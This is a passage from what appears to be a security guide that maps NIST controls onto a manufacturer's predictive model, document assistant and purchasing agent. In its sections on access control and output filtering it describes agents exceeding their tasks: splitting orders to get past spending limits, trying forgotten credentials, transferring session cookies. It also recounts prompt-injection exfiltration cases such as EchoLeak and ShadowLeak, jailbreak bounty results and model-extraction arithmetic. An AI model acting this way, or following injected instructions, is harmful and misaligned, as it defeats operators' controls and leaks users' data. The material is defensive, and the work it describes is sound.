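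Unlike the detectors in the previous section, this guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the system works. But the sensor attack described there lowered a worn bearing's reading from 9 to 5.5 mm/s, a change of 3.5 mm/s, or 2.3 units. To cover it at the same 90%, the team would need noise with a standard deviation of about 2.7 mm/s. Healthy machines vibrate at up to 6 mm/s, so noise that large would nearly fill the gap between healthy and worn, and the model could no longer tell them apart reliably.

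Adversarial training has the same limit, because a reading of 5.5 is normal for a healthy machine. Both methods help when an attacker makes small changes near the decision threshold, but the manufacturer still needs the second sensor for larger changes.

Cohen and colleagues found that stronger smoothing reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With light noise (σ = 0.25), the system classified 67% of photographs correctly, and for 49% it could also guarantee the correct answer within a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy dropped to 44%. For the failure model, the team should measure how many more breakdowns it misses with smoothing, since breakdowns are rare and an overall accuracy figure could hide the misses.

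### Training a language model to refuse and to rank instructions

Developers of language models use refusal training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for refusing such requests. This helps against jailbreaks, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests, such as a technician's question about how to open a safety guard for a repair.

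Refusal training does little to protect the purchasing agent, because an order for ten times too many bearings doesn't look harmful. Whether the agent should place it depends on who asked for it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes training a model to give the designer's system prompt priority over the user's messages, and the user's messages priority over text from tools. In training examples where these sources conflicted, the correct response was to follow the higher-ranking one and ignore the other.

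The trained model resisted more attacks, including types it wasn't trained on, but also refused some harmless requests. The ranking is still learned behaviour that no software enforces, so the manufacturer should record it as a measure that reduces the risk of prompt injection, and record the residual risk alongside it.

Recent tests show progress, but a large risk remains. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes prompt-injection tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The model therefore seems to have consistently resisted attacks in some scenarios but failed in others after enough attempts.

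Models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In Kurakin and colleagues' 2026 tests, described in the previous section, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in far more scenarios than the other six models. Such results don't show how much of a model's resistance comes from instruction training and how much from its general ability. The manufacturer's choice of model is a security decision, and the matrix should record the exact version and the reason for choosing it.

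### Prompts, tools and settings under configuration control

An agent's behavior can change without any change to its weights. If someone deleted "ask a manager about unusual prices" from the purchasing agent's system prompt, the agent might place orders that it previously would have queried. A new tool or a misleading saved note could have a similar effect. Checking a signature on the weights would not detect any of these changes.

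Two controls in SP 800-53 apply here. CM-02 requires a baseline configuration, which is an agreed record of how the system should be set up. CM-04 requires an impact analysis before a change. Both are already in the set of controls that NIST calls the moderate baseline, and NIST's January draft extends the guidance for each.

Under the draft's CM-02, the record should include the machine-learning libraries, the model's architecture, its configuration files, and the settings of the data and training pipelines. Under CM-04, the analysis should also examine how a change affects the model's behaviour, because a minor configuration change can significantly alter a predictive model's results. For example, a new library version might fill in missing sensor values differently. The manufacturer could run both versions on the same past readings and investigate every machine whose score crosses the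 threshold in only one of them.

NIST wrote this text for predictive AI, so it doesn't mention prompts, tool lists or memory. It also assigns CM-02 only to the training and maintenance phases, although an agent's owner often changes tools and prompts during deployment. The manufacturer can keep both control numbers and add the missing items, since an assessor would still check a record of the configuration and an analysis of each change.

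| Part of the baseline | Failure model | Purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Hashes of the signed files | Exact version name at the supplier |
| Instructions | None | Full text of the system prompt |
| Tools and actions | The rule that opens work orders | Name, description and permissions of each tool |
| Data and memory | Input variables, scaling values, training-data version | Rules for what the agent may save, and for how long |
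| Settings | Score threshold | Spending limit, maximum number of steps, sampling settings |
| Software | Libraries and drivers | Agent framework and connectors to other systems |

The agent changes its memory during normal work, and nobody could approve every note in advance. The baseline should therefore contain the rules for saving notes, and the company should keep dated copies of the memory so that it can restore an earlier version.

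Before deploying a change to a prompt or tool, the team should repeat the agent's ordinary tasks and its prompt-injection tests in a separate test environment, which NIST lists as a candidate control under CM-04(01). The team should run each test several times, because the agent may act differently on identical requests. The team would then catch a change that makes the agent faster but lets through more malicious instructions before it costs money.

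### Evidence from the supplier of a hosted model

A customer of a hosted model can't encrypt the model's weights, check its signature when it loads or change how the supplier trained it. In Google's *Controls*, a list that accompanies its Secure AI Framework, the entries on model access and model integrity apply to customers only "if storing models". The manufacturer therefore has to apply these controls to the email sorter, but for the language models it can only ask the suppliers about them.

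Customers can base their requests to vendors on NIST's draft. In the entries on threat modelling (SA-11(02)) and quality metrics (SA-15(01)), NIST assumes that a company uses consistent methods and metrics whether it develops the AI system or buys it. NIST also expects the company not to deploy a model that falls short of the company's own metrics. The manufacturer could set a maximum attack success rate for the purchasing agent and refuse any new model version that exceeds it.

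| Control at the supplier | Evidence to request |
| --- | --- |
| Encryption and restricted access to weights | An independent audit that covers the systems where the weights are stored, including retired disks |
| Signature check at loading | A description of where the check runs, and a record of a test in which it rejected an altered file |
| Isolation and limits on outgoing traffic | The audit's findings on separation between customers and on tests of bulk copying |
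| Refusal and instruction training | Test results for the exact version on offer, with the types of attack, the number of attempts, and whether filters were on |
| Configuration control | Fixed version names, notice before a change, and enough time to test the replacement |

The last two rows matter most to the manufacturer. A low attack success rate means little if the supplier allowed only one attempt per scenario or tested an earlier model. Suppliers also sometimes offer a model name such as "latest", which can refer to a different model from one day to the next. The manufacturer should choose a fixed version where it can, and run a small set of the same tests every week to catch unannounced changes.

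## Access control: who may ask, read and act

A customer of a hosted model can decide who sends the model questions, which documents enter the prompt and what other software does with the answer, even though the customer can't inspect the weights. The catalogue entries AC-06 (least privilege) and AC-03 (access enforcement) cover these decisions for all three of the manufacturer's systems.

Each system needs different permissions. The team has to decide who may query the failure model, change its data or retrain it. It also has to set rules for what the technicians' assistant may read on behalf of the person asking, and for what the purchasing agent may do, for whom and for how long.

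### Separate identities around the failure model

NIST suggests separate identities for each training pipeline, for inference services (the programs that run a model and return its answers) and for the software that monitors those services. The manufacturer's prediction service is a likely target because it receives data from the factory network all day. If it shared an account with the training job, an intruder who took over the service could also read the repair records and save a doctored model for the next release, and the log would show all of this under one account name.

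| Identity | May | May not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor gateway | Submit readings from registered machines and add them to the history | Change earlier readings |
| Technician | File a repair record under their own name | Edit a colleague's record or start a retraining run |
| Training job | Read the history and repair records, save new versions for testing | Install a version |
| Prediction service | Load the current version and return scores | Read repair records |
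| Monitoring service | Read scores and raise alarms | Change the model or its data |
| Release process | Install an approved version | Change the training data |

The last column can serve as a test plan. The team logs in with each account, tries every forbidden action and saves the refusals as evidence.

### A query budget, and an attacker with 50 accounts

As long as only the sensor gateway can submit readings, outsiders have almost no way to query the model. If the manufacturer lets customers who own the same machines submit readings through a website, someone could collect enough predictions to train a copy of the model (model extraction) and then practise evasion on the copy.

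The team tries this itself and finds that making a useful copy takes about 20,000 answers. It limits each account to 100 queries a day.

- With one account, an attacker needs 20,000 ÷ 100 = 200 days.
- With 50 accounts, an attacker needs 20,000 ÷ (50 × 100) = 4 days.

None of the 50 accounts exceeds its budget. If the website asks only for an email address, opening them costs next to nothing.

The company should therefore limit queries by registered machine, since machines are harder to multiply than accounts. It could allow each machine ten queries a day, whoever submits them. A customer with five machines would get 50 queries a day across all its accounts and would need 400 days to complete an attack. An attacker could still combine stolen logins from many customers, so the team should also monitor the total. If customers normally send 3,000 queries a day, another 5,000 would stand out.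 But an attacker who sent only 500 a day would finish in 40 days, and the 17% rise might pass for a busy month. A hard cap on the total would stop that, but the attacker could use up the cap and lock out honest customers.

A budget does much less for a simple model. If the failure model were a logistic regression with 12 inputs, its score p would follow this equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

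The attacker chooses the inputs x and receives p, so only b and the 12 weights w are unknown. Each exact answer supplies one equation, so 13 well-chosen queries are enough to recover the whole model. One account could send them within a few hours on its first day. Returning a less precise score would protect the model more in this case than reducing the query budget.

Membership inference can need even fewer queries. An attacker who already has a record can submit it once and check whether the model is unusually confident, as models sometimes are about their training examples. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as a guessing game. The attacker prepares two training sets that differ in one record, the company trains a model on one of them, and the attacker has to tell from the model which set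 the company used.

Villa and colleagues argue that a model that completely defeated this attacker would be useless. If swapping any single training record made no noticeable difference to the model, swapping them all one at a time wouldn't either, so the model can't have learned anything from them. Companies that use differential privacy, which NIST lists as a candidate under SI-19(06), accept incomplete protection. They limit how much any one record can influence the model and lose some accuracy. The paper's access-control alternatives are to leave private data out of the training set or to restrict who sees the outputs. For the failure model, the manufacturer can delete the technicians' names before training.

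The manufacturer can file the query budget under SC-07(10) and the alarm on unusual queries under SI-04(02). The record should include the extraction test that the budget is based on.

### What the assistant may read for this technician

A technician asks the assistant why a supplier changed the tightening torque for the bearing cap on a press. Three documents in the search index deal with the change. The manual gives the old value and a service bulletin gives the new one, and every technician may read both. The third is a letter in which the supplier agrees to pay for a bearing that failed at the old torque. Only the legal and purchasing departments may read it.

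In the incorrect design, the assistant searches with one service account that can read everything, and the system prompt contains a rule to reveal only what the technician may see. The search fetches all three documents, since the letter explains the change better than the bulletin. The model answers that the supplier raised the torque after a failure and paid compensation. This happens without an attack, because the model writes a complete answer from the text in its input.

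The correct design checks permissions before the model receives any text:

1. The technician logs in, and the assistant passes the technician's identity to the search service.
2. The search service looks up the technician's current groups in the company's identity system.
3. It searches only the passages whose source documents those groups may read.
4. It checks the chosen passages against the document store once more, in case somebody changed the permissions after the company built the index.
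5. The model receives the manual and the bulletin, and its answer gives the new torque and the reason stated in the bulletin.

The letter never enters the prompt, so no follow-up question can draw it out.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports the same advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They would apply the company's existing permissions at the moment of retrieval. If a person can't open a record in the ordinary application, software acting for that person shouldn't be able to fetch it either.

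An access boundary has to block a forbidden request regardless of its wording. A system prompt can't do that, because it is only text in the model's input, and rewording other parts of the input can change the model's answer.

Agents sometimes disclose secrets without being asked for them. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, which sells identity software. When researchers told one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, it entered all its stored passwords and keys into a visible field. Another agent disclosed a token and only afterwards warned that somebody should revoke it. The article doesn't report how often this happened, and Okta profits from the conclusion, but the cases are evidence against trusting a model to keep secrets.

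A team can still get the correct design wrong in its details:

- If the search picks the five best passages from the whole index and then removes the forbidden ones, the technician may be left with one passage or none. The permission filter has to come first.
- If the assistant stores answers for reuse, a technician could receive one that it wrote for a lawyer an hour earlier. Stored answers need the same permissions as the documents behind them.
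- If the company fine-tunes a model on confidential letters, no retrieval check applies, because the weights don't record which document a fact came from. Everybody who may use the model can then potentially get at the letters.
- If the shared drive was always open to all staff by mistake, the assistant makes the mistake far easier to exploit. People rarely browse thousands of folders, but they do ask questions.

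For the evidence field, the team can plant a document that only the legal department may read, include a unique phrase in it, and then ask about it as a technician. The team should look for the phrase in both the logged prompt and the answer, because a model may receive a passage without mentioning it.

Permission checks do nothing against prompt injection in documents that the technician is allowed to read.

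### An identity for the agent, and NIST's 2026 project

Employees often get an agent working by giving it their own password. FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log may then show the employee's account but not whether the employee or the agent acted. In the August 2026 NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, two of the agency's identity specialists call for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. TechInformed describes a further step, in which operators keep a registry of agents and deny access to any agent or key not listed in it.

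The post belongs to a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined the project in February and received more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October.

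Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. They give every agent an accountable identity that traces back to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that the company can revoke. People step in when the stakes are higher. The agent's permissions stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and a record it can't alter shows what it did.

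NIST acknowledges that today's standards and products don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and NCCoE still invites comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The manufacturer can use the principles as a checklist for its agent, but an auditor probably won't have a finished standard to test against.

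### Whose rights the agent uses

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user, within that user's permissions, from agents started by a schedule, an event or another agent. The purchasing agent could work either way.

Suppose an agent has its own standing rights to order from any approved supplier. A technician with no purchasing rights asks it for a €3,000 tool. The order system checks the agent's rights, finds them sufficient and accepts the order. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its authority for somebody who lacks it. Six national cybersecurity agencies warned in a May 2026 guide, quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, that companies take longer to notice such misuse because the agent acts under a trusted identity and the logs look legitimate.

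| Situation | Agent with its own standing rights | Agent limited to its user's rights | Agent limited to its user's rights and the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A technician asks for something only buyers may order | The order goes through | Refused | Refused |
| A hostile email arrives while the agent works for a buyer | It can misuse everything the agent may do | It can misuse everything the buyer may do | It can misuse only what the task allows |
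| Stock runs low at night | The agent can reorder | Nobody is there to lend it rights | It needs a narrow permission of its own |

The middle design handles the technician's case but not the hostile email. If the email leads the agent to send a supplier its rival's prices, the agent stays within the buyer's rights, because buyers may read all price lists. The supplier then benefits from the buyer's authority. Limiting the agent to what the task requires, as well as to the buyer's rights, closes much of this gap. According to FedScoop, authority should match the "task, resource and duration involved".

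The agent should then have only the permissions that appear in all three of these lists:

- The buyer may place orders up to €50,000, add suppliers and read every price list.
- The agent may place orders up to €5,000 with approved suppliers and read their price lists.
- The task is to buy 40 bearings from one approved supplier for at most €600, using that supplier's price list.

The agent can't add a supplier, because its own permissions don't include that. It can't read a rival's prices either, because the task doesn't include them. The task's spending limit also blocks an order for ten times too many bearings. At €12 each, 400 bearings cost €4,800, which is within the agent's general limit but eight times the task's limit.

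This works only if the limits come from the buyer's form or from a fixed stock rule. If the agent wrote them after reading the supplier's email, the supplier could influence them. For night-time orders, the manufacturer can give the agent a separate identity that has a named owner and may reorder listed parts in fixed quantities.

### Credentials that expire with the task

If passing on access is difficult, people share their passwords. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who has to ask a file's owner, Alice, before he can let Carol read it. If Alice is away, he will probably lend Carol his login. The company needs to make it easier to lend an agent narrow rights than to paste in a key.

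For the bearings, it could work like this:

1. The buyer approves the task in the purchasing system.
2. The identity system checks the buyer and the agent, then issues a token, a short signed message that other software accepts as proof of permission. The token names both of them, the supplier, the €600 limit and the order system as its only valid recipient. It expires after 15 minutes.
3. The program that runs the agent attaches the token to the order. The model never receives the token, so it can't type it into a form.
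4. The order system compares the order with the token, subtracts the price from the €600 and refuses anything that doesn't fit.
5. The token expires, or somebody revokes it earlier.

An ordinary long-lived key gives access to anybody who holds it, and NIST notes that such keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. Standards already exist for most of these steps. OAuth 2.0 is a common system for delegating access, and its Rich Authorization Requests extension allows finer permissions than the broad categories in traditional tokens. Another extension, DPoP, makes the sender prove it has a particular secret key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

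Even a short-lived token can be harmful, since an agent could place hundreds of orders in 15 minutes. The order system in the example therefore counts the total spent. The company must also be able to revoke tokens quickly, and many companies apparently can't. Zuplo cites a survey by Kiteworks, another vendor, in which 60% of organisations said they couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

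### Allowlists for tools and network destinations

A tool allowlist lists the tools an agent may call, and a program outside the model blocks calls to any others. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this the most important design pattern for agent security, according to Help Net Security. They suggest checking each call with a policy engine such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent. The purchasing agent needs tools for checking stock, reading a price list, replying to a supplier and placing an order, but not for changing a supplier's bank details. The rules should also cover the details of a call, for example by letting the agent reply only to the address the company has on file.

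Researchers disagree about who should write these rules, and Villa and colleagues compare several proposals. Progent applies rules that people write in advance, and offers a language model to help write and update them. Conseca has a language model write new rules for each task, using only trusted information, because fixed rules tend to be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. Both systems enforce the rules with ordinary code.

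Villa and colleagues see weaknesses in both Progent and Conseca. People make mistakes in long lists of rules, and a hostile tool result might cause Progent's model to relax them. Conseca checks one action at a time, so a compromised agent could reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless. A third system, ControlValve, restricts the order of steps, but a language model draws up the permitted sequences and may make them too permissive. Villa and colleagues base these objections on reading the designs and don't report how often an attack would succeed. For a purchasing agent with four tools, people can write the rules by hand and keep them short.

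A tool list also no longer covers every system the agent can reach once a tool can run code or open web pages. As a second limit, the manufacturer can use network rules to block all connections from the agent's server except those to the hosted model, the mailbox, the stock database and the order system. The agent could still leak data through the mailbox, which it needs for its work. Backups belong in storage that the agent's credentials can't access.

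### Meta's Rule of Two and its critics

Meta published a simple test for such combinations in October 2025, under the name "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. The purchasing agent has all three, so Meta's rule would require either human approval of its actions or another reliable check.

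The rule resembles the "lethal trifecta" from OWASP's guide, and Rittenhouse and Johnson also warn against combining three similar capabilities. The trifecta is about leaking data, while Meta's third property also includes changes such as placing an order.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the phrase "lethal trifecta", welcomed the rule but objected to one of the pairs it permits, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. For example, an agent with no confidential information could still order 400 bearings because of a line in a supplier's email.

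Memory causes another difficulty because the rule applies within one session. A note that the purchasing agent saves on Monday can bring a supplier's text into a Thursday session that seems to have no untrusted input, so the manufacturer should count saved notes as untrusted input. The rule is still a quick way to find the agents that need attention first, but a score of two doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

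### When an agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved

Access rules also have to hold when nobody is attacking. SC Media reports that in the Okta tests, some agents went beyond their instructions to finish their tasks, either by using other tools or by trying to transfer session cookies (the data that keeps a user logged in). NIST similarly warns that an agent with tight permissions may exploit a flaw or find forgotten credentials to gain more access.

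Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents during training or evaluation, and about half affected outside parties. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for "control incidents". According to their definition, reproduced in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the task or ensuring human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor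 an adversary directed the action. The agencies call an event a near-miss if it presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

Applied to the purchasing agent, the definitions would sort events roughly like this:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hidden instruction in an email leads the agent to send out a price list | No | An adversary directed the action |
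| The order system refuses a €6,000 order, so the agent places two for €3,000 | Yes, if the company considers it significant | Nobody directed the agent to get around the limit |
| The agent finds an administrator's old key and tries it, but the key has expired | Probably a near-miss | A valid key would have worked |
| The agent misreads a price list and orders the wrong bearings within its limits | Probably not | It made a mistake but didn't get around a control |

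The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, though they say the practices can also apply to companies that deploy them. Much of their advice on access suits the manufacturer, including least privilege, a strict network allowlist with a monitored gateway, and single-use infrastructure, where each task starts on a fresh server that the company deletes afterwards. The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

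They also recommend canaries, which are traps that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch. The manufacturer could leave a fake administrator key in a shared folder and raise an alarm if anything tries to use it.

If an agent exceeds its task, the company should revoke its credentials and pause similar agents. Disconnecting one server may not be enough, because the agent works through other services. Participants in a NIST workshop in May raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Before restarting the agent, the company should check that the alarms, logs, network rules and permission limits work. It can also replay the incident to test whether the improved controls would have caught it.

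The TechRadar article criticises the practices for recommending monitoring of the model, the software around it, the host and the network, but not of the identities and tokens a deployed agent uses to act. Mitiga sells security services, so the author has an interest in the subject. But the criticism is fair for the manufacturer, whose best evidence is in the logs of its identity and order systems, because the agent can add entries to those logs only by taking an action.

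A team needs a period of normal activity to compare those logs against. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before adjusting detection rules, and Help Net Security remarks that the riskiest agents keep running in the meantime. The manufacturer could have a buyer approve every order during that period.

The article's other objection is that the definition leaves out prompt injection. This exclusion may be reasonable for a developer studying how its own agents behave, but it is a poor rule for classifying an incident on the day it happens, when nobody may know yet whether an email or the agent itself caused it. The manufacturer's incident form should let staff write "unknown" under cause, and staff should revoke the agent's credentials in either case.

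## Output filtering: from rounded scores to blocked actions

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-53) covers output filtering in SI-15. This single-sentence control requires an organisation to check that the output of certain programs is consistent with the "expected content". NIST's discussion adds that filtering should detect extraneous content, keep it off the screen and alert the monitoring tools. The control has a blank for the list of programs but none for the expected content, so each team has to define that itself.

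An engineer can define acceptable output for the failure model in a minute, because the output is one number between 0 and 1. Nobody could list all the acceptable answers from the technicians' assistant, although a program can check some parts of an answer, such as links and torque values. The purchasing agent can do the most damage, but much of its output is easier to check than the assistant's, because each order it proposes is a short set of fields that a program can compare with the company's records.

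### Range checks and fail-safe values for scores

An output filter can reject any score below 0 or above 1, and any result that isn't a number. But a score that passes can still be wrong. If an attacker has falsified a vibration reading, the model may return 0.04, which is within the allowed range and normal for a healthy machine.

Checks across many scores are more useful. Suppose the manufacturer has 400 machines and the rule usually opens five work orders a day. The manufacturer can raise an alarm if the rule opens 50 in a day or none for a week, or if a machine's score drops from 0.7 to 0.1 without a repair.

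The system can also abstain, returning no score when the model has little basis for one, such as for a type of machine missing from its training data. The company then has to decide what the work-order rule does without a score. SI-17, on fail-safe procedures, requires a list of failures with a response to each. NIST gives alerting an operator, shutting down a process and doing nothing as possible responses.

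For one machine, the safe response is an inspection. But if the factory network fails and all 400 scores disappear at once, 400 inspections would overwhelm the technicians. It would be better to call the head of maintenance and put the machines back on a fixed inspection schedule until the network recovers.

### What a rounded score hides

A company can also reveal less of each score. On its customer website, the manufacturer could show "inspect" or "no action" instead of 0.8731. This makes the model harder to copy. Hiding the full score was also once a popular defence against membership inference, since the early attacks relied on it.

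*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls hiding or distorting these scores "confidence masking" and shows that it doesn't prevent the attack. An attacker can estimate how far a record lies from the model's decision boundary, the line where the label changes, by submitting altered versions of the record and watching when the label flips. Training records tend to lie further from the boundary.

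In a logistic regression, the distance d follows directly from the hidden score p:

d = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the overall size of the model's weights. If ‖w‖ is 1.5, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 1.96, and a score of 0.60 to about 0.27. Someone who can measure the distance therefore learns as much as someone who sees the score. The researchers expected roughly the same to hold for neural networks, and their experiments supported this.

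They compared the attack with a simple guess that every record the model gets wrong was not in the training data. When half of the tested records are training records, the accuracy of that guess is:

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

A model with 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on new data would give the guesser 60% accuracy. The label-only attacks consistently did better than this, and the best of them matched attacks that used the full scores. On data other than images, with 10,000 queries, they came within four percentage points of the full-score attacks. The MemGuard defence had almost no effect on label-only attacks because it alters the scores but never the label. Only differential privacy and strong L2 regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, meaningfully reduced the leak.

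Choquette-Choo and colleagues used small training sets on which models overfit badly, and all the attacks weakened as the sets grew. *OSLO* (2024) reports that earlier label-only attacks typically needed many queries and had trouble identifying training records without also wrongly flagging many others. The manufacturer allows ten queries a day per machine, so 10,000 queries would take almost three years on one machine. But *OSLO* presents a "one-shot" attack, so a query limit may not hinder attackers much for long.

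Showing only the label is still sensible, because customers need only the decision. The manufacturer can document this measure under SC-07(10), the control against exfiltration, and keep the full scores for its own monitoring. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) includes exfiltration testing in its guidance for that control, at a frequency that may depend on how sensitive the data is.

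### The checkable parts of an answer

The assistant's answers are free text, but another program usually interprets them before anyone reads them. A browser treats certain characters as page code, and encoding those characters makes the browser display them instead of running them. A database treats certain words as commands, and parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, make it treat the model's text as data. A shell, which runs typed commands, should never receive text that the model wrote, but the program can let the model choose from a few fixed commands. None of these measures depends on judging what the text means, so an attacker can't bypass them by rewording it.

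Redaction is less dependable. A program can find staff numbers by their fixed format, but it may mistake a ten-digit part number for a phone number, and people's names follow no format. For a fixed secret such as a password, a program can search the answer for it. This catches exact copies and, with some effort, simple variations, but it would miss a summary of a confidential letter, so the retrieval permissions from the previous section have to keep such letters out of the prompt.

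The manufacturer could usefully add its own check for torque values. The program extracts every torque value from the answer and looks for it in the retrieved passages. If any value is missing, the technician sees the original passage instead of the answer. The check catches numbers the model made up, but not false numbers in a poisoned manual.

### Anthropic's content classifiers

Companies filter harmful content with classifiers that score the text itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes training examples from the rules, so the company can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer token by token so that the software can stop the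 answer partway through.

The paper reports on two versions, which passed different tests. To test the first, a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions.

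A second version was practical to deploy. The team tested it with automated attacks, whereas the thousands of hours of human testing were on the stricter prototype. The second version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types excluded from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

One apparent success in the contest came from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A team should therefore test both the classifier and whether the software stops sending an answer once it is flagged.

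*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through a long, harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. The new classifier reads the question and answer together. To save money, a probe (a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal values) screens all traffic first, and only the 5.5% it flags as suspicious goes to a larger classifier.

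The table shows how the design developed. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
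| One classifier for question and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the second row, and the reduction from the previous generation is about 29-fold. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table shows that the previous generation refused only 0.073%.

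The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because it rests on a single jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 jailbreaks on average. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time with no improvement in the system. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with much effort and automated tools.

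Even so, these classifiers have held up better than the prompt-injection filters described in the section on input validation. One likely reason is that the attacker needs a usable answer, and disguising an answer tends to make it worse. When the researchers applied two such disguises to hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

The manufacturer's supplier runs this control, which covers weapons and won't flag a wrong torque value or a leaked price list. The manufacturer could have a classifier trained on its own rules, but it could infer little from the published figures about how well that classifier would work.

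### EchoLeak and the answer that leaked data on display

An AI assistant's answer can leak data without displaying it. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the instructions, it put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the outsider's server without a click.

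Three safeguards failed. A classifier for injected instructions missed an email that read like normal business correspondence. A filter removed links written in one style but not in another. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

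The use layer should have stopped the leak. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so ordinary permissions offered no protection, and input filters will always miss some malicious emails. But a summary of someone's emails is not expected to include an image at an address the model composed. If the program that displayed the answers had blocked all content from such addresses, the attack would have failed. Reddy and Gujral's table of controls lists information flow (AC-04), boundary protection (SC-07) and monitoring (SI-04) for this part of the attack, but output filtering (SI-15) belongs there too.

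The remedy had been used before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that let a phishing email make Copilot hide inbox data in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon solved a similar problem in its assistant Q for Business by not displaying links.

The manufacturer's assistant needs links so technicians can open the manual. The model can return a document number, and the program can build the link from its own list. Remote images have no purpose in these answers, so the program should never load them.

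A display filter would not have helped against ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A hidden instruction in an email could make the research agent visit a web address that contained the stolen data. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and the monitoring at the user's company could miss it. If a system can act, its filter has to examine actions as well as the text on the screen.

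### One purchase order through the checks

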